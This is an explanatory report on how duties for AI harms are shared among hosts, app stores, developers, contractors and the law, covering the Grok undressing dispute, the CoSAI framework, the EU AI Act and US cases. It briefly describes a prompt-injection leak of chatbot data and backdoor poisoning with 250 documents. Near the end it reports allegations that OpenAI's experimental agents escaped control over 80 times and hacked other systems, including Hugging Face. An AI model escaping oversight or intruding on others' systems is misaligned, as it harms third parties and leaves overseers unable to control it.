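Other companies can still limit who uses a model after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 calculates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. A home computer can't run a model of that size, so most people will use it through a hosting company, which can keep logs, add filters and cut off customers.

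Moonshot also has some leverage over the largest hosts. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, any company that offers the model as a service and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. That agreement could require the host to watch for cyberattacks and report them. A developer that can collect fees from its hosts can hardly claim to have no influence over them. But a licence won't restrain a criminal group or a government that runs the model on its own servers.

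Sites such as Hugging Face, which offer weights for download, have less control. They can scan files, require users to identify themselves, and take a model down, but they can't do anything about copies elsewhere. Corrections don't automatically reach every copy either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists two corrections the company made in January, and another user has uploaded a duplicate of it to Hugging Face. If Moonshot corrects its files again, the duplicate won't change until that user updates it. A host that learns of a serious fault should therefore look for duplicates as well as the original.

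Registries of agent tools raise a similar problem. They list tools that let an agent read email or search a company's database. The registry's operator can check who published a tool and remove it from the list, but usually can't see what the tool does after a company installs it. Removal may also come too late, as it did with the malicious versions of LiteLLM, so checks before publication are more useful than a quick response afterwards. The firm that builds the agent should still decide which tools the agent may use, because a harmless email tool becomes dangerous in an agent that follows instructions in strangers' messages.

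### Pressure on app stores over Grok

App stores have a stronger position, since they review each app and update before it reaches users. This power became important in January 2026 in a dispute over Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users had discovered that Grok would digitally undress people in photographs, including children. News Ghana's *Women's Groups Demand Removal of X and Grok from App Stores* cites a study of more than 20,000 images generated by Grok, which found that 53% included people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be children.

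Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X, Musk's social network, from their app stores. Nearly 30 advocacy groups made the same demand and accused both companies of profiting from abuse. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. X restricted Grok's image editing to paying subscribers and blocked some edits in countries where they are illegal. Reuters then found that Grok would still put people in bikinis on request.

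Apple said nothing in public but pressed the developers in private, as The Indian Express' *Apple threatened to kick Musk's Grok AI chatbot off App Store* reports. Apple found that both X and Grok broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update because the changes didn't go far enough. After the next round, Apple was satisfied with X but rejected Grok again and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version of Grok that it considered substantially improved. These details came out in April through a letter Apple had sent to senators. Google also kept Grok in its store.

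*Apple Accuses Elon Musk's X App Of 'Still' Making Non-Consensual Deepfakes* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes X as saying that it prohibits such images and that xAI monitors use, filters requests and updates its models often. These safeguards also show what xAI controls. It ran the model itself and could have blocked these requests from the start, so it bears the main responsibility.

Apple could only accept or reject the whole app, and people could still have used Grok in a web browser. But Apple's threat evidently had some effect and placed little burden on the company. Under Wood's conditions, Apple had a clear duty to use its leverage because it distributed the app, it could make a difference, and the harm was serious. Apple's secrecy is harder to defend because outsiders could not judge whether the changes were adequate.

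The dispute did not settle how stores should treat similar apps. In July, San Francisco's city attorney ordered Apple to remove eight "nudify" apps from its store and Google to remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Apple took down several of these apps, according to Pal's *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (2026). Three months later, Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that test accounts for a 13-year-old could reach 135 apps that could digitally undress people, although both stores prohibit such apps.

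Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, argues that the app stores are answerable because they keep hosting these apps and earning money from them. Sherman, who helped run the January campaign, puts Apple's and Google's revenue from the apps at $3.9 billion, but the Tech Transparency Project gives that figure as the apps' own revenue, of which a store normally takes a commission. The argument doesn't depend on the exact sum, because a store that bans a type of app, takes a share of its sales and has received repeated warnings can't plausibly say it didn't know.

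Finding the apps is harder than banning them. Sherman cites a WIRED investigation that found more than 400 apps that could make such images, many of which appeared to be ordinary AI tools. Reviewers who check only an app's description will miss any feature it leaves out, so stores need to test what image apps produce.

The Tech Transparency Project also found that apps kept working on its test phones after Apple and Google removed them from their stores. If such an app relies on an image model that runs on a server, the company running the model can still disable the feature on every phone. A store that removes such an app should therefore tell that company, which may not have known what its customer was selling.

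## What have developers agreed to answer for?

Developers have set out some of their responsibilities in safety frameworks, customer terms and joint declarations. Most of these documents concern what a model can do, and few cover the chips, power and data behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has tried to divide duties along more of the supply chain in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which its governing board approved on 26 May.

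### One accountable party for each activity

CoSAI starts from the cloud industry's division between provider and customer, and sorts an AI system into five layers.

| Layer | What belongs to it | Who mainly answers for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business and usage | Policies, legal compliance, staff training | The organisation using the system |
| Information | Data, and who or what may see it | The organisation using the system; the model's developer |
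| Application | The product, its safeguards and its connections to tools | The application developer; the maker of the agent software |
| Platform | The computers and services that run the model | The cloud company; the model's developer |
| Model | Training data, training, testing and documentation | The model's developer |

It then describes eight roles: model developers, data suppliers, cloud platforms, companies that run models for others, makers of agent software, application developers, users, and the people who govern AI within an organisation. One company can have several roles. The central rule is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, even if others help or do most of the work.

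CoSAI wants to prevent a familiar argument after an incident, in which the model's developer blames the way the customer set the model up, the cloud company blames its tenant, and the application team blames the model. Its main example is a customer-service chatbot. An attacker sends the chatbot a malicious prompt, which gets past its safeguards and makes it reveal personal data from a connected database. Four parties each own a control that failed:

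- The model's developer answers for how easily the prompt fooled the model, and for documenting that weakness.
- The cloud company answers for keeping customers' systems apart, so that the damage can't spread.
- The application developer answers for checking what users type and for limiting which data the chatbot can reach.
- The organisation that deployed the chatbot answers for deciding which data was sensitive, what the chatbot could use, and how staff would respond to an incident.

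This is a good way to organise repairs, because all four can start work without first agreeing on who was most at fault. CoSAI (2026) describes that as the purpose in its announcement. But the people whose data leaked still don't know who owes them compensation, because CoSAI leaves liability and penalties to law and contracts.

The rule is harder to apply to agents. CoSAI gives the maker of the agent software "primary" responsibility for safety controls on the agent's use of tools, and gives the application developer "supporting" responsibility. That could fit the rule if "primary" means accountable. But elsewhere CoSAI makes the application developer accountable for the application's safety systems and its connections to outside data, and lists the maker of the agent software as support. If an agent deletes a customer's files through a poorly secured tool, each company can point to a passage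 that makes the other accountable. For the most autonomous agents, CoSAI drops the rule and gives the two companies "shared accountability" for the agent's behaviour.

The exception is probably unavoidable. A single owner works well for a part that can fail by itself, such as a password check. An agent's behaviour depends on the model, the software around it and the tools it can use, so no one company controls it all. The companies still need to agree in advance who will stop the agent and who will investigate, because "shared accountability" doesn't settle either question.

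CoSAI asks model developers to verify the sources and licences of their training data, track that data from raw material to finished model, and secure both their training infrastructure and the software they depend on. A developer that accepted these duties could not blame a poisoned dataset entirely on the contractor that sold it. However, the tables that assign tasks have no column for data suppliers, and CoSAI gives chip makers and power companies no role at all.

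The framework is also not binding. Anthropic and Meta contributed to it, along with Cisco, IBM, Intel and ServiceNow, but it carries a disclaimer that CoSAI's members may not share its views.

### What the companies' own safety frameworks cover

The largest developers have also published frameworks for their own models.

| Document | Risks it covers | Models it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Catastrophes, for example from biological weapons or sabotage by AI systems | Risk reports cover all public models, and internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds |
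| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, 15 April 2025 | Severe harm through biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI that improves itself | Models that reach set levels of capability |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, 28 May 2026 | "Catastrophic" and "systemic" risks as Californian and EU law define them | Models OpenAI has released, and some internal ones that might evade oversight |
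| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Severe risks from high-impact capabilities | Its most advanced models |

These frameworks make developers answerable for some harm done by other people. If a terrorist group could use a model to make a biological weapon, the developer has to limit what users can get from the model and protect the weights from theft. Anthropic recommends that developers centrally control outside software and its updates to prevent such thefts. Hackers reached Mercor through such software. Anthropic also has a senior official check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against its policy.

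The frameworks set a very high threshold. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A missed penicillin allergy is far below that. The frameworks also don't apply to a contractor's leak of passport scans, a crawler that overloads a website or a rise in electricity prices, because none of these comes from a dangerous capability of the model. Some developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have made separate promises about electricity.

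Anthropic has narrowed what it promises to do alone. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following those recommendations alone, because the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if the careful ones paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

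This is a stronger argument than the excuse Thompson rejects, that someone else would have done the same. Anthropic claims that pausing while competitors continue could make the world less safe, not just fail to help. But a company that profits from continuing is a poor judge of whether that is true. As a partial check, if Anthropic justifies a decision largely by comparing itself with competitors, the policy requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though this will rarely apply in a close race.

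Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticises Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments and for adding a separate legal compliance framework with no binding rules for models used inside the company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays the criticism and the reply of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei lists decisions the company made to its own disadvantage, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. Those decisions are evidence of good conduct, but a customer or neighbour can't rely on them as they could on a fixed promise.

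According to OpenAI (2026), its governance framework shows how its practices fit new laws, while its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026. OpenAI was still applying that framework on 1 September, when it classified a model as having critical hacking ability for the first time in *Path to Astra*.

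The governance framework's limited coverage of internal models is a weakness because a model can damage other companies' systems before it is released. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, a change it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

All of these frameworks rely on the company to judge itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article in the newsletter frontierrisk, calls the latest version of that framework an improvement, particularly on security, but describes its governance section as thin and its external accountability as limited.

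### What customers have to accept

Usage policies make customers responsible for some of the smaller and more common risks. Under Anthropic's revised policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, a customer that uses Claude for high-risk work in health, law or finance must have a person who can review and change Claude's recommendations. When Claude controls a machine, a qualified person must watch it and be able to stop it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 and Google's of December 2024 also restrict high-stakes automated decisions made without human supervision.

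It makes sense to give the customer the duty to provide a human reviewer, because the customer controls how its staff use the product. But the same clause helps turn the doctor into the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues describe. The duty is fair only if the developer also tells customers which mistakes to look for.

Contracts can also include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal costs. In late 2023, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over their use of certain AI products. The developers thereby accepted responsibility for one risk in the data supply, which is reasonable because customers can't know what is in the training data. These copyright indemnities don't cover other kinds of loss, such as a hospital's losses when a patient has an allergic reaction.

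The warranties were much less generous. OpenAI's 2024 terms for consumers outside Europe offered its services "as is" and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but someone with a free account can't.

### Engineers who answered only for their own module

*Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (Widder and Nafus, 2023) describes how people who build AI systems understand their duties, which written policies don't reveal. It is the source of the interviews that Brown cites, in which 27 engineers from industry, universities and open-source projects treated AI's harms as somebody else's job. Many also felt powerless to act on the questions in responsible AI guidelines.

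Widder and Nafus trace this partly to how engineers write software. They divide a program into modules so that each person can work on one without understanding the rest. The engineers applied the same idea to ethics, taking care of their own module and expecting the people before or after them in the chain to deal with harm. Attention to customers and reputation also affected which problems they took up, and some of the remaining work was left to low-status staff.

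Twenty-seven interviews can't show how common this attitude was, and they took place before agents were in wide use. But they suggest that CoSAI's approach of giving each part of a system one owner could reinforce engineers' belief that everything else is someone else's problem. CoSAI at least requires each part to have an owner, whereas the engineers often assumed that one existed. Widder and Nafus want engineers to start from their own position and ask what they owe the people whose work connects with theirs. For example, an engineer who cleans data could tell the team that trains the model which records looked suspicious.

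### What companies tell investors

Companies may be franker about AI risks when silence could get them into legal trouble. Firms registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these disclosures with cases in which AI had caused harm.

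The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI risk into 24 types of risk, such as privacy violations and security flaws. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from before and after the event, so they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk.

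| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Two November 2024 incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings from before and after the incident both covered that type of risk. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, and neither filing covered that type of harm.

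Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. The researchers suggest that companies disclose a risk in their filings when someone can make them pay for it. Scams fit this explanation. Companies never disclosed the type of risk in 42% of fraud and manipulation cases, and victims of a deepfake advertisement on Facebook bear the loss themselves, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

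Companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the AI system, but in 24% where they only deployed someone else's. Deployers may be relying on general warnings about faulty products or regard the risk as the provider's.

Companies are disclosing more types of risk. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it stayed above 95% for harms to society. But general warnings take little effort, and companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases. Another 23 incidents led them to change their wording to mention the product or harm involved.

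The study's databases rely on press coverage, which focuses on large, English-speaking companies. The sample leaves out companies that weren't registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which has more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. A match means only that a filing mentioned the right type of risk, so the researchers treat the half that companies disclosed as an upper bound. They also couldn't see what an incident cost a company, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company a little or a lot.

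A company that warns investors about lawsuits is protecting itself, not promising to prevent harm or compensate anyone. The filings are good evidence of which harms companies expect to pay for, but much weaker evidence of which harms they believe they should pay for.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

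Shared alerts could be valuable for infrastructure that several developers use. If one developer finds malicious code in a common library, the others can remove it before it spreads. Without a deadline, though, a signer can wait for its lawyers to approve an alert, which would have been far too slow for the attack on LiteLLM.

### Should companies divide the duties themselves?

Speed and technical knowledge are good reasons to let developers define their own responsibilities. CoSAI produced its framework in about a year, and it is more specific than laws usually are. It distinguishes six levels of autonomy for agents and moves duties from users towards the companies that build the agent as its autonomy increases. At the top two levels, it calls for testing the off switch every month or after each new deployment. Engineers can revise such details as agents change, whereas a legislature might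 need years.

Promises that can be revised quickly are also easier to weaken. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the first dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic publishes each change by the day it takes effect and will commission an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether the company followed its own procedures but not whether the results were safe.

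A more serious objection is that the stronger party usually writes the terms. All the contributors CoSAI names are technology companies. CoSAI advises organisations that use fully autonomous agents to demand contract clauses that make the agent's supplier accountable for outcomes. A large bank may get such a clause, but a clinic may not, given Brown's warning about small deployers.

Voluntary rules are therefore most useful for dividing technical work among companies that can all refuse a bad deal. They are a poor way to decide what companies owe to people who didn't agree to the terms, such as the patient in the hospital example, the households whose electricity bills rise and the volunteers whose websites slow down.

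## What does the law require of each party?

A patient harmed by a missed allergy can't enforce a developer's own safety framework, but legislatures and courts can impose duties on companies without their agreement. The EU's AI Act assigns duties in advance, and a separate directive covers compensation for harm. The United States has no comparable federal statute, so courts mostly decide each company's duties after someone is injured, though a few states regulate the largest developers.

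### When another firm becomes the provider

The AI Act places most of the duties for a high-risk AI system on its "provider", usually the company that sells the system under its own name, even if it had no part in training the underlying model. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and Annex I lists laws on products, such as medical devices, in which AI can be high-risk. The provider has to manage the system's risks, document it and put it through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements) before selling it.

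A deployer such as a hospital has fewer duties. It must assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If following the instructions seems to create a danger, it must stop using the system and report the problem.

Software that only transcribes consultations might fall outside the high-risk category. The version that answers a doctor's questions about allergies is more likely to count as a medical device, because doctors would rely on its answers when they prescribe.

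Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the current text of Article 25, which makes another company the provider in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

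*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of the third situation. A company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the system's purpose, even if it made no technical changes. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if its recruiters rank the applicants themselves and only ask the chat system to summarise CVs. If that were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers.

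A modification is "substantial" if the original assessment did not plan for it and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. Schnurr points out that the first provider can therefore choose strategically how many later changes to plan for in its assessment. Customers can make those changes without a new assessment, so a narrow assessment leaves more of the work to them.

### What the first provider still owes

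The first provider no longer counts as the provider of a system that another firm has taken over, but it has to help its successor. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to specify that help. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Where relevant, the first provider must:

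- supply enough technical documentation for the new provider to assess whether the system complies;
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes;
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

These duties remain subject to the protection of trade secrets, which leaves room for argument about how much a developer can hold back.

The first provider can also opt out of all these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that never wanted its chatbot to screen job applicants. But it also lets a developer keep quiet about failures it knows of by adding a sentence to its terms, even if it suspects that some customers will ignore it. A developer whose usage policy permits work in medicine or recruitment under human supervision would find it harder to claim it had opted out.

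The software firm in the hospital example builds and sells its own product, so it is the provider from the start and the developer is its supplier. A different paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The opt-out does not apply to this requirement.

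Suppliers that publish free and open-source tools don't need an agreement, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open-weight model therefore apparently needs one, even though the volunteers who maintain a software library don't. The developer probably couldn't sign an agreement with every firm that downloads the weights, so publishing a standard document with the model might be the best it could do.

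The requirement also seems to cover only direct suppliers. The labelling contractor supplies the developer, not the software firm, so the software firm has to rely on whatever the developer passes on.

The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of these duties finable under the Act, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. The duty to make a written agreement binds both sides, so a large developer that refuses to sign one is also breaking the law. This gives a small customer some leverage, though a developer can still decline to sell.

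These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which would include the hospital's allergy tool. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and one sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may not last long for products built on language models, because developers often replace the models. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and they could usefully settle whether a new model counts as a significant change.

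Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it designed the system for this purpose, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The preamble sets higher expectations for providers that keep control of a system through a website or platform, and takes open-source release into account when describing which corrections are reasonable. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make such material. Under these rules, xAI would be responsible for Grok's safeguards, but an app store that merely offers another company's app has no new duty.

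### When retraining a model makes someone its provider

Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested each model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and can't do. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The duty to protect infrastructure applies whoever owns it, so a developer that rents its data centre must get adequate protection from its landlord.

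A firm that retrains someone else's model can take on these duties itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold: the firm becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Suppose the developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the software firm uses another 5 × 10²⁴ to train the model on medical records:

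Threshold: 3 × 10²⁵ ÷ 3 = 10²⁵ operations

Modification: 5 × 10²⁴ operations, or half the threshold

The firm does not become the model's provider, even though its retraining would occupy 10,000 chips for about two weeks at the speeds in the earlier training example. Most firms use far less computing power. A firm that did enough retraining to become a provider would have to document its own changes, but not the developer's original work.

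Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards with little computing power. A brief round of training could make the medical model much worse at recording allergies while using a tiny fraction of the threshold.

When retraining falls below the threshold, the AI Act may not require anyone to update the model's documentation. The developer must keep its own documentation current, but it may not know about the retraining. The software firm must document its finished product if that product is high-risk. But suppose it also licenses the retrained model to a company that makes appointment-booking software, which isn't high-risk. The booking company receives the developer's documentation, which accurately describes the model before retraining, and the AI Act requires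 neither supplier to correct it. A contract could require the correction, but only if the booking company thinks to ask for it.

### Whom could the patient sue in Europe?

Fines under the AI Act don't compensate an injured patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does more to help injured people get compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

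Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the company that makes an AI system is its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but an injured patient still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that whether a product is defective depends partly on its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale.

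The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, provided that the component made the product defective. A component can be intangible. It can also be a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. Applied to the hospital example, the directive probably works like this:

| Party | Could the patient sue under the directive? |
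| --- | --- |
| Software firm | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Developer | Yes, if the model's tendency to guess is a defect that made the product unsafe |
| Cloud company | Possibly, if running the model counts as a service that is part of the product |
| Labelling contractor | Probably not, because the directive does not treat information as a product |
| Chip maker and power company | Not on these facts, because nothing was wrong with the chips or the power |
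| Hospital and doctor | No, unless the hospital substantially modified the product; national rules on medical negligence apply instead |

If several companies are liable for the same harm, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient could claim the whole loss from the developer even if the software firm was bankrupt. The developer could then recover part of the money from the cloud company if that company was also liable, but the developer would have to pay the bankrupt firm's share.

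A component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the manufacturer's instructions. The developer could use this defence if the only problem was the 20-minute limit on recordings, but not for the bad labels, because those affected the model before the software firm bought it. A manufacturer can agree in advance not to recover its losses from a very small software supplier, which protects start-ups without reducing what the patient receives.

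Proof is often the patient's biggest problem, and the directive goes part of the way towards Hilbert's proposal that courts should presume a defect. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. This is one reason the delay to the AI Act matters for patients. The Act's high-risk rules for medical devices don't apply to software firms until August 2028, so until then a patient can't use a breach of them as evidence.

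The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover a hospital's lost income or a household's higher electricity bill. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for that product, but the volunteers who wrote the software are not.

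National law decides most other claims. The Commission proposed common rules to help people sue over AI when someone was at fault, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Negligence and component suppliers in the United States

An American patient could sue the developer, the software firm or the hospital for negligence without a contract with any of them. The 1916 ruling against Buick helped establish that. Some state and private lawsuits against AI developers also rely on strict liability. For example, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

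The same complaint alleges "negligent undertaking". Under this rule, a company that takes on a task to protect other people can be liable for doing it carelessly if the carelessness raises the danger or if someone relied on the company to do the task. The rule could give legal force to some of the industry's voluntary promises. For example, a developer might tell hospitals that it monitors its models for medical errors, then stop after the hospitals have dropped their own checks because of that promise. The rule could also discourage developers from making specific promises.

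Courts treat suppliers of components more leniently than makers of finished products. Many follow a rule in the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law. Under that rule, a component supplier is liable only if a defect in the component caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration created the defect that caused the harm.

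Under this rule, a developer that only sells access to a general model has a good defence if the software firm caused the fault by retraining the model. The defence is weaker if the developer's engineers spent three months helping the firm adapt the model for hospitals. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to help with such work, which is bad for safety when the developer knows most about the model's faults. EU law, by contrast, requires suppliers to help.

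One American judge has applied the rule to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue product liability claims against the app's maker, and against Google as a component manufacturer, because she alleged that Google had helped integrate its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial, and no higher court has decided whether a language model is a product or a component.

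### Companies that supply only the infrastructure

A cloud company that rents chips to a criminal has even better protection from liability. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding the terrorist group responsible, which had recruited through their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same services as everyone else and had no special duty to remove it. To aid a wrong, a company has to participate in it consciously and culpably, and knowing that some customers are criminals isn't enough.

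The Supreme Court took a similar view of copyright in *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026. Record companies had sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve subscribers whom they had repeatedly accused of piracy, and a jury had awarded them $1 billion. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended them to infringe. The record companies could have proved that intent by showing that Cox had encouraged piracy or designed a service specifically for it.

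These decisions interpret a terrorism statute and copyright law, so they don't bind state courts in ordinary negligence cases. But they suggest that a compute provider is fairly safe from liability if it rents out general-purpose machines and does nothing to encourage crime. An app store that promotes a "nudify" app and takes a share of its sales is in a weaker position than Cox, because it has chosen and advertised a particular product.

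The court had good reason to be cautious, because if knowledge alone created liability, cloud companies would have to cut off customers, including hospitals and small developers, after every unproven accusation. But the result is far more lenient than the UN and OECD standards, so an American company that ignores a warning may violate those standards without breaking the law. Legislators and regulators can still impose specific duties, as the Commerce Department has done by requiring customer checks for advanced chips.

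### What California and New York ask of developers

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026 and makes some of the promises in developers' safety frameworks enforceable. According to Fortune (2026), large developers must publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether they do. The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

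In an early accusation reported by Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its GPT-5.3 Codex model without following its own framework. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The dispute shows that this kind of law is harder to enforce against a company with a vague framework than against one that made precise promises.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is largely modelled on California's law. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

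Both laws focus on developers and disasters. Fortune gives California's threshold as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, which excludes a missed allergy, as does OpenAI's own framework. The frameworks the laws require must cover the security of unreleased model weights, which gives a developer a reason to check its compute provider's security. But neither law sets duties for compute providers, data contractors or app stores, and neither gives victims a right to compensation. Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so a model that breaks into another company's computers and steals data might not qualify.

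### California's case against OpenAI

California relied on two older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns incidents in which OpenAI's experimental agents entered other organisations' systems, including an attack on Hugging Face in July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards during testing, and missed signs that the models had escaped.

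California's first claim against OpenAI is unfair competition. The state argues that the company misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that its agents unlawfully accessed other companies' systems. The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means something that interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus injunctions and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct.

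OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be much higher if the court counted every person whom a misleading statement reached. But the state mainly wants to make OpenAI change its practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

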